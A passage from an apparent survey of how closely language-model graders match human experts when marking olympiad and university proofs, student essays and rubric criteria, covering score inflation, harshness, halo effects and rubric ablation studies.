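The sample of 200 proofs is too small to rank the top four graders, and GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. Two small open models were not measurably worse than Claude and Gemini, although grading the proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude. Among the three cheap graders, DeepSeek had the highest kappa and Gemma the lowest on the full 1,000 proofs, but the two swapped places on another collection, ProofBench.

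Grayzel also tried a stricter rule, under which a proof passed only if all three cheap graders passed it. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' on 87.9% of the full 1,000 proofs. About 310 proofs passed, and the experts had failed 45 of them, or about one in seven.

The experts had given 32 of these 45 proofs 4 or 5 points, just short of a pass, but the graders could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. A grader that judged a proof mostly right but incomplete therefore had to round down to 1 or up to a pass. In *RefGrader*, a 2025 study of olympiad grading, Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar weakness without such a simple explanation. Models reliably flagged wrong solutions, including subtly wrong ones, but calibrated partial credit badly.

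To investigate the remaining disagreements, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier scores. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap graders on 18. Its decisions often depended on standards, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. This suggests that some of the disagreement is about how much a proof must spell out, which a grader with a better grasp of the mathematics would not resolve.

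### Score inflation at university level

University mathematics covers more theory than olympiad problems, and its marking standards are less uniform than the established olympiad conventions. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, tested graders on 272 problems from ten fields at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five solvers attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, usually with two experts per problem and a third to settle disagreements. Seven model graders then marked the same proofs.

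The experts' average score was 0.795. GPT-5.2 Pro came closest with 0.830, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 0.855, Qwen 2.5 Max with 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick with 0.901. Llama therefore inflated scores by 0.106 overall. The +0.36 in the paper's abstract is Llama's inflation in combinatorics, its worst field. The abstract's figures for Qwen (+0.30), DeepSeek-V3 (+0.20) and Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.18) are also each model's highest inflation in any one field.

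The combinatorics figure may rest on as few as 11 problems, since the published pass rates for that field are all multiples of one-eleventh. At least one of these problems asks for a proof of a false statement. It defines E(n,k) as the number of orderings of 1 to n with exactly k descents, meaning places where the next number is smaller. The solver must prove that E(n,0) − E(n,1) + E(n,2) − … equals the number of orderings that alternately rise and fall. For n = 2, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but at least one ordering alternates. The rubric includes a warning that the sum is zero when n is even. A grader that passes a supposed proof of the original claim makes a mistake, but a problem like this is a poor basis for estimating how graders treat ordinary proofs.

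Pass rates can also hide errors. The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs, where a pass meant a score of at least 0.9. The next table shows the results for three of the graders. The last two columns, and the share of good proofs that Llama and GPT-5.2 Pro failed, are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Pass rate | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Passes that experts had failed | Kappa |
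|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 27% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 17% | 0.56 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', only 4.5 points too high. But it gave the wrong verdict on about 21% of all proofs. The pass rate didn't reflect this because the proofs it wrongly failed offset most of the ones it wrongly passed. GPT-5.2 Pro had a slightly higher pass rate and made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the experts failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

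These results may understate the graders' ability. The graders had to return a score before writing a justification, so they couldn't base the score on a written analysis. The published prompt also contains only the rubric and the proof, with no separate problem statement or reference solution. Gonzalez and colleagues inspected other runs in which the graders could write an analysis, and report that the graders often described a serious flaw but still gave a generous score. They don't say how much the analysis improved agreement.

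Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether a stricter rubric would help. The expert rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while the course-specific rubric penalised advanced theorems that the solver used without deriving them. The change had little effect on GPT-5.2 Pro, whose correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67 and whose mean absolute error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. They call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a model's existing standard for a good proof overrides its instructions.

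The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the experts marked the proofs only against the expert rubric. A grader that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly would have penalised some proofs that the experts had no reason to mark down, which would have lowered its agreement with them. The verdicts did change somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 failed 16.1% of the good proofs under the course-specific rubric, up from 12.3%, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of the bad ones, down from 38.0%. Without expert scores for the course-specific rubric, nobody can tell how large the change should have been.

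### Proofs with planted errors

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The errors matched specific deductions in the marking schemes, such as a deduction for applying a lemma without justification. Two annotators marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.76.

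When given a reference solution and marking scheme, all 14 models in the main comparison had a weighted kappa below 0.70. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Three of the four models examined more closely graded too generously, even when each took the most common score from 16 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.6 points too harsh on average and had by far the best weighted kappa, 0.64, compared with 0.45 for Gemini.

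The sample is only 48 solutions to six problems, so the gap between DeepSeek and the human annotators could be partly chance. The gap for Gemini is too large for that to be likely. Apart from the planted errors, the solutions follow the reference solution, so a grader that relies on resemblance to the reference will overrate them. Errors that solvers make themselves may be easier to notice, since they often come with other signs of confusion.

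Ospanov and colleagues improved Gemini's results without retraining it. Their method has the model write a justification for each of the eight possible scores and then rate how fair each justification is, rating those for promising scores more often. Gemini's weighted kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average inflation fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. The gain suggests that Gemini could detect many of the planted faults once it had to justify a low score. The method helped DeepSeek less, raising its weighted kappa from 0.64 to 0.66.

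### Why false proofs pass

A false proof can consist almost entirely of true statements and familiar moves. One IMO-Bench problem gives positive numbers x, y, z and t with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt and asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. A solver correctly recalled that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then substituted this into the given condition and concluded that

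8 × (xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt.

The substitution is invalid because the sum being at least as large as two other quantities doesn't determine how those two compare. The numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1 satisfy the given condition, since 28 ≥ 20, but they make the left side of the solver's inequality about 16.9 and the right side 20. Experts gave the solution zero, while the model grader described the substitution as a correct step. Every formula in the passage looks like part of a standard olympiad argument, so a grader can find the error only by checking whether one line follows from the others.

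Missing conditions are even harder to catch, because the proof may contain no false sentence. One graph theory problem in QEDBench asks for the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which requires the graph to be connected. Experts gave 0.5 to proofs that never assumed connectedness, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory problems, experts attributed most failures on one topic to invented claims, while the model grader classed the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. The paper suggests that the grader has trouble detecting subtle errors in definitions within long proofs.

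Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. The rest were presented as finished proofs. A grader that relies on overall impression will find a problem statement, a sequence of lemmas and a confident conclusion whether or not the argument is valid. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so a good overall impression is weak evidence of correctness.

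Formatting may add to this effect. Gonzalez and colleagues measured the density of LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematical symbols, in each proof. Denser proofs got higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (a correlation of 0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not from GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.04). Each of these correlations would explain less than 3% of the variation in scores. They also don't control for quality, so denser proofs may have scored higher because they were more complete. But all three models graded the same proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed best with the experts, didn't score the denser ones higher. That makes it more likely that the other two were responding partly to appearance.

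A grader can also find a flaw but give it the wrong weight. One analysis problem requires a function that belongs to the space Lᵖ but to no other space L^q. GPT-5.2 Pro identified that a solver's function failed for every q smaller than p, but still gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of the claim. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several responses that contained only the problem statement and a software error message. Its justification for one of these scores begins by stating that the response contains no mathematical argument. The grader had to give a score before explaining it, so these scores may reflect the grading procedure more than the model's ability to recognise an empty proof.

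### Graders that are too harsh

Some graders make the opposite mistake. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a model grader with teaching assistants in an undergraduate course spanning computer science and economics. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a grader built from o3-mini each used the same rubric to mark a sample of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The model also had the instructor's solution.

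The two assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67% of the marks and with the undergraduates on 63%. Its agreement with the graduate assistants fell sharply in the later parts of the question, which built on the earlier ones. It matched them on every answer to the first part but on only 33% of answers to the last, where the assistants matched each other on 93%.

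In many of these disagreements, the model had correctly found a mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also lowered marks when students left out steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when their method differed from the instructor's. The assistants knew the course's conventions from teaching these students, while the model had only the written rubric, which left room for judgment about whether an error was major or minor.

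The study used one question and a small model that was already old by February 2026, so its percentages can't be used to judge current graders, but the same kinds of harshness appear elsewhere. In IMO-Bench, a solver's geometry proof differed from the reference solution, and its key lemma omitted a necessary condition. An expert saw that this was easy to repair and gave the proof 6 points out of 7, while the model grader called the argument fundamentally flawed and gave it zero. In QEDBench, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs in complex analysis about 0.15 lower than experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that these graders required routine steps in standard calculations to be written out, while experts did not.

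The same grader can therefore be too lenient in one field and too harsh in another. DeepSeek-V3 gave scores 0.20 too high in its most lenient field and 0.14 too low in complex analysis. Subtracting a constant from all its scores would correct the average but further lower the scores that are already too low.

### Solving a problem and grading a proof

The results for individual models show that being able to solve a problem is not enough to grade answers to it well, although it helps a model identify where the difficulties lie. Gonzalez and colleagues cite work by Krumdick and colleagues in which model graders failed on problems they could not solve themselves.

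On IMO-Bench, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally good at writing proofs, scoring 54.8% and 55.2% on the basic set and 20.5% and 17.6% on the advanced one. But when they graded the 1,000 proofs, o3 chose the right category 54.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. Gemini Deep Think was a far better solver than either, yet it was right slightly less often than o3, at 50.2%. It did have the smallest average error, so its wrong grades tended to be closer to the correct ones.

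Similarly, in QEDBench, Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest solver, and experts passed 86.4% of its proofs. As a grader under the course-specific rubric, it passed 41.1% of the proofs that experts had failed. This may be partly because bad proofs are concentrated on hard problems, so a model that solves most of the benchmark can still be unable to solve many of the problems where it has to detect errors.

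Grading a proof also requires different skills from writing one. A solver can choose a method it knows well and avoid steps it can't justify, but a grader must understand whatever method the solver chose, decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and notice unstated conditions. The grader must also know how much detail the examiners expect and how many points to deduct for an error, questions a solver can avoid by writing out every step.

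Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested had trouble grading their own proofs, even though those proofs use methods the models can use. This suggests that checking a proof is not simply a matter of solving the problem again. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, lower than its accuracy on any other solver's proofs. The other three models all judged o3's proofs more accurately than o3 did, so those proofs were not just unusually hard to grade. The samples are small, but a plausible explanation is that a model that accepted a faulty step when writing a proof will often accept it again when grading.

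## Do graders agree with people on each criterion or only on the total?

Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth one point each. A person reads a solution and credits criteria 1 and 2, while a model grader credits criteria 3 and 4. Both give 2 out of 4, so their totals agree even though they disagree on every criterion. If the first two criteria cover the derivation and the last two cover the answer and its units, the person judged the derivation sound and the answer wrong, while the model grader scored them the other way around.

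With any rubric that adds up several criteria, a grader can get the total right while misjudging individual criteria. Suppose that n criteria carry equal weight, and that the grader wrongly credits F of them and wrongly fails M. The share of wrong verdicts is (F + M)/n, but the error in the total is only (F − M)/n, because opposite mistakes cancel. If a solution meets five of ten criteria and the grader has an independent 20% chance of getting each verdict wrong, the total will be correct about 32% of the time, but all ten verdicts will be correct only about 11% of the time. About two-thirds of the correct totals will therefore include at least two wrong verdicts.

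When a grader's mistakes on individual criteria all go the same way, they add up in the total. A grader that wrongly fails one criterion in ten and makes no other mistakes agrees with people on 90% of criteria, but gives totals that are all about 10 points too low out of 100. Agreement on the criteria and agreement on the total are therefore separate results, and many papers report only one of them.

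### Separate marks for essay traits

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared open models with human markers on three collections of student essays. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted kappa of 0.60 on 24,728 essays that each received one overall mark. On 6,482 essays by English learners, which had separate marks for six traits, its kappa ranged from 0.57 for cohesion to 0.20 for grammar. The essays and scales differed, so this doesn't show that the model would agree with markers better on the total than on the traits of the same essay.

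The low figure for grammar also doesn't mean that the model couldn't tell good grammar from bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, it marked grammar 1.04 points lower than people did on average, and weighted kappa penalises a constant difference like this. If b is the average difference and s_h and s_m are the standard deviations of the human and model marks, removing the difference would change kappa to

κ_w × (s_h² + s_m² + b²) / (s_h² + s_m²).

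For grammar, this gives 0.203 × 1.85/0.77 = 0.49. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to all six traits. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of the collection.

| Trait | Weighted kappa | Average difference from people | Kappa without that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
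| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |

Most of the gap between cohesion and grammar therefore comes from harsh marking. Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small set of essays, estimating the average difference between their marks and the model's, and correcting for it. Five essays were enough to detect the difference for most combinations of model, trait and prompt on this collection. But the correction does little when the model marks some essays too high and others too low. On the third collection, the model's marks for content were only 0.18 points too high on average, yet its kappa was still only 0.39.

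Newer models have the same tendency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three fast, inexpensive models from 2026 on a sample of the English learners' essays. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human label on 14%, 15% and 30% of trait marks, respectively. A single human rater matched the others' average, rounded to a whole level, 51% of the time. People gave a 4 or 5 for 36% of the marks, while each of the three models did so for at most about 4%.

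Part of this apparent harshness comes from how the paper rounded the human labels. Nearly half of the average human marks fell exactly between two levels, and rounding them up raised the average label by almost a quarter of a level, which is too little to explain why the graders gave almost no high marks. The graders also agreed with one another more than with people. Including Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and no text, their average weighted kappa was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human labels.

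*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much correcting for harshness reduces grading error. Twelve model graders marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, each worth up to 200 points. Their totals all correlated with the human totals at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest grader's average total was 219 points below the most lenient one's. That is an average of 44 points per competency, more than one 40-point step on the marking scale. Correcting each grader's average with 100 essays marked by people reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error remained because the graders also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

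### When one impression affects every mark

Halo is a rater's tendency to let one overall impression affect every separate mark. For example, a grader impressed by an essay's fluent opening might also give it more credit for its argument and use of evidence. The marks then contain less independent information than they seem to.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit predicted each mark from the quality of the essay, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency. It then checked whether a grader's residuals, the parts of the marks that the prediction didn't explain, were correlated across competencies. The correlation averaged 0.264 across the 12 graders and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

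Halo can also make the total less accurate, because errors with a common cause don't cancel. Suppose the residuals are all error, with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of five residuals is then (1 + 4ρ)/5 times the variance of one. This factor is 0.20 with no halo (ρ = 0) and 0.41, about twice as large, at ρ = 0.264.

When models and people marked the same traits on the same English essays, the models showed less halo than either human rater. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli had first compared the models' figure of 0.264 with an average of 0.148 for trained raters, a difference just over the margin of 0.10 set in advance. But those raters had marked different traits on English essays, so that comparison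 doesn't show that models have more halo than people.

Sunkavalli treats the first comparison as superseded and the question as still open. This caution is justified because the statistic depends heavily on which raters are included. For the same people, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they were analysed with the models.

Halo in human ratings is also a problem for validation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a correlation of 0.94 between people's ratings for correctness and for overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies. The two qualities may really go together in these replies, or the raters may have had trouble separating them. If the raters had trouble, a grader that judged correctness by itself, as it should, would agree with them less.

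### Yes-or-no criteria in long answers

HealthBench compared its model grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on its many small criteria. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as a macro F1 of 0.709.

F1 combines two rates for one kind of verdict. For the verdict "met", precision P is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the expert shares, and recall R is the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Then

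F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". This prevents a lenient grader from scoring well just because most criteria are met. The grader described earlier that passed everything and still agreed with people 80% of the time would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

Newer graders still disagree with physicians fairly often. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of physicians on 70.4% of a sample of HealthBench verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. Because these figures are percentages of matching verdicts, comparing them with the 0.709 from 2025 can't show whether graders have improved. All three graders are also their companies' cheaper models.

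ResearchRubrics, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, applies the same approach to research reports. It has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three commercial research agents answered every request, and nine annotators judged the 303 reports. Annotators and model graders could mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The graders' macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with all three levels. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the team counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", but that was still at least 12 points below the best agreement between people.

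Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because chance agreement is higher with two levels than with three. A grader that guessed at random, but used each verdict as often as the experts did, would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa reduces the two-level average from 0.73 to about 0.46 and the three-level average from 0.55 to about 0.32. Agreement is still better with two levels, but the gap shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.14.

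The second reason is that macro F1 gives each level equal weight, however rare it is. The change in the agents' scores between the two schemes suggests that partial verdicts accounted for only about 12% to 16% of the points. If F1 were 0.75 for "satisfied", 0.65 for "not satisfied" and 0.25 for "partially satisfied", macro F1 would be 0.55, even though the grader would be doing reasonably well on the verdicts that decide most of the score.

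Merging the levels also discards information, as a pass mark does. If one grader calls a derivation incomplete and another calls it absent, they count as agreeing once those two levels are merged, although neither has become more accurate.

### Disagreement about what "met" means

In some studies, graders and experts seem to apply different standards to the same criterion. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. Another model extracted ten criteria for each research goal from a published paper. Experts in machine learning, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all checked plans from the original model and the trained one.

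When experts marked a criterion as unmet, the model graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the graders were accurate, because a grader that failed every criterion would agree 100% of the time. The experts accepted 74% of the criteria for the original model's plans and 80% for the trained model's. On a separate set of computer science goals, the three graders credited the same two models with only 32% and 36% of the criteria. If they were equally strict on the plans that the experts read, they credited fewer than half of the criteria the experts accepted.

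The instructions probably explain much of this difference. Goel and colleagues report that the experts usually accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The model graders could credit it only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as missing detail, weak justification and unnecessary cost. A model could therefore reject a criterion that an expert accepted, even if both had identified the same weakness.

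The trained model did better under both standards, so the difference in strictness may not matter much for comparing the two models. It matters more for a statement such as "the plan meets 80% of the requirements". The study also reports a kappa of 0.297 between the experts and the three graders together, but this measures agreement on which of two plans was better overall, not on individual criteria.

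The wording of a criterion can also affect agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 on two levels by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because the rewriting changed what the criteria required. If the annotators had judged only against the original wording, even a grader that applied the new criteria perfectly would have disagreed with them.

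More detailed rubrics don't consistently improve a grader's agreement with people. When Kucia and colleagues gave their best model the full description of each level instead of only the scale, its weighted kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.60 for the single overall mark, but its average kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.24 for the six traits of the English learners' essays. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another.

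Sunkavalli tested whether paraphrasing a rubric changed how graders ranked from harshest to most lenient. In Portuguese the ranking stayed nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. In English tau was 0.56, so about a fifth of the pairs of graders switched order. A correction for harshness may therefore stop working if someone rewords the rubric.

### Totals that validate only the total

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded answers to 615 questions from business school cases. Each question had a checklist based on the instructor's solution, with about 14 criteria on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each criterion as met or unmet, and each answer's score was the share marked as met.

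The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores on the ten answers that all three annotators had graded. With so few answers, a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the study is too small to show how well the scores agree. Each annotator had also written a separate rubric before seeing the automated one, so the correlation reflects disagreement about both what a good answer should contain and whether each answer contained it. It doesn't compare verdicts on the same criterion.

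The annotators were more favourable after seeing the automated results, rating 96% of the scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they considered the automated score as good as their own or better. But a total can look acceptable even when some of the verdicts behind it are wrong, as in the four-criterion example.

This is a particular problem for the benchmark's second measure, the share of answers that meet every criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit but gave complete answers to only 49.6% of questions. Errors cannot cancel in this measure, because one wrongly failed criterion makes a complete answer count as incomplete. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of met criteria at random, it would reject about half of all complete answers to a question with 14 criteria. Wrongly credited criteria would instead raise the share of answers counted as complete.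 Without criterion-level agreement, it is hard to say how many of the answers marked incomplete were missing something.

Patel and colleagues also had three models grade the same answers. All three ranked the solvers in the same order on average, but their rankings on single questions were identical only 35% of the time. The average ranking of these three solvers therefore seems to depend little on which model grades them, but explanations of why one solver did better on a particular question seem to depend on it much more.

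### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

Marking each criterion in a separate call, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, should reduce halo. When Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive graders, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Lower halo doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a grader can still make unrelated mistakes on different criteria.

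*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends the whole rubric as the default. It compares five grader designs on four sets of responses that experts had scored. Two of the sets, BioTAQ and TwistDNA, allow a direct comparison of the two ways of marking. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, with up to 22 items per answer, and TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents ordering DNA online. The table gives the mean absolute error in the total as a share of the scale, so 0.12 means the grader was off by 12% of the scale on average.

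| Grader | BioTAQ, whole rubric | BioTAQ, one item at a time | TwistDNA, whole rubric | TwistDNA, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On BioTAQ, separate marking helped the three smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once, while larger ones can manage, but they say the gains fall within the error bars. On TwistDNA, separate marking was worse for all five models, including the small ones, so this explanation can't fully account for the results.

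The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points for the single-rubric method, compares the tested models with weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus. Those models also read the whole rubric in one call, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model rather than a difference between these designs.

Dev and colleagues also had a model break a general scale into a hierarchy of smaller criteria. On HarmBench, a set of responses to harmful requests, this raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. But the new criteria may have measured something different from the original scale, so this result is weak evidence against marking existing criteria separately.

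*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that it mattered less whether graders judged each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric in one. Its three main graders marked the same responses from seven benchmarks both ways, and the paper's conclusions about accuracy, shared errors and cost stayed the same. For example, when Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models made the same mistake 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's, although a change in how the provider routed requests may have affected the DeepSeek figure.

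The two studies conflict on whether splitting a rubric harms a capable grader, but they tested somewhat different things. Dev and colleagues used older models that did not reason at length before answering, and they measured errors in the total. The model either gave the response one score using the whole rubric or gave separate yes-or-no verdicts that a program added up. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the graders gave a verdict on every criterion in both modes, and the paper compared those verdicts with human labels.

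A grader that gives one overall score can come close to the experts' total without judging each criterion correctly. The RAND results therefore support whole-rubric marking for someone who needs only a total, at least with models like those it tested. They give little guidance to someone who wants to know which step of a solution failed and so needs a verdict on each criterion. A grader can give all those verdicts in a single call, but this risks a stronger halo effect.

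## Which part of a rubric makes the grading accurate?

A grader that uses a rubric often receives the accepted answer or a worked solution, a list of criteria, and the points for each criterion. Researchers test which of these makes the scores accurate through ablation studies, in which they remove one part at a time and regrade the same responses. Two such studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. On exam questions, the graders needed the official answer but not the criteria. On mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came from the marking scheme and less came from the reference solution.

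### Exam questions without their criteria

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams. Each model, at each of three levels of reasoning effort, answered every question and then graded all the answers. More effort in answering changed a model's average score by up to 0.143 of full marks, while more effort in grading changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Larger models gave much the same scores. Lin concludes that grading with a good rubric takes little intelligence.

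Lin's ablations covered 12 questions with detailed scoring rules. Lin measured reliability as the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between single graders. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The 12 questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. Three were essays with no official answer, so both ablations left the graders with the same materials. The graders' scores clearly separated the solvers on only five questions. Without the official answer, the spread between solvers was 108% of its original size on a mathematics question and 102% on a civics question, probably because the graders could work out those answers themselves. The median for the five questions was 68%, so only two questions could have had the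 lowest values, which were 30% to 36%.

Lin also never tested the criteria without the official answer. If the two contain much the same information, a grader could do well with either one and do badly only without both. The results fit that possibility equally well. They show that the official answer was enough on these questions, but not that it contributed more than the criteria would have alone.

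### The proofs and marking schemes in ProofBench

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They presented their dataset, ProofBench, at ICLR 2026. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the undergraduate Putnam competition. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in total.

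Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from its reference solution. Experts with olympiad or Putnam experience then used the schemes to score the proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts scored 41% of the proofs independently and were within one point of each other on 87.5% of those.

The grading scheme for problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO shows what a grader receives. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The solver must prove that P has a nonreal root.

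The reference solution is a proof by contradiction that assumes all the roots are real. It uses only k + 1 of the roots, so n = k + 1. Removing one root at a time gives n polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, so the zeros can be in only n − 2 positions, and two of the n polynomials must have a zero in the same position.

Let Q be what remains of P after removing both of the corresponding factors, x + r₁ and x + r₂. The two polynomials are then (x + r₂)Q and (x + r₁)Q. If bₘ is the coefficient of xᵐ in Q and the shared zero is at xᵐ, then

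r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0.

Since r₁ and r₂ differ, bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are both zero. The solution finishes by proving that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct.

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Show that two of the polynomials have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that Q has two consecutive zero coefficients | 2 |
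| Prove that this is impossible when all roots are real and distinct | 2 |

The scheme also limits a proof that stops after the shared zero to 3 points, and one with a flawed final lemma to 5. A proof loses one point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. Stating theorems or checking particular examples earns no points. The problem states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to match.

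### Removing the scheme or the solution

Ma and colleagues gave six model graders the reference solution, the marking scheme, both, or neither. The table shows the mean absolute error against the experts' scores, in points out of 7.

| Grader | Both | Scheme only | Solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.069 | 1.330 | 1.680 |
| GPT-5 | 1.055 | 1.018 | 1.400 | 1.708 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.142 | 1.910 | 2.107 |
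| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.298 | 2.736 | 2.842 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.234 | 1.504 | 1.914 |
| GPT-4o | 2.197 | 1.827 | 2.371 | 3.001 |

For o3, the scheme alone reduced the error by 0.611 points and the reference solution alone by 0.350. Together, they reduced it by 0.716, so most of what the solution contributed was already in the scheme. They overlap because a scheme like the one above is an outline of the solution with points attached.

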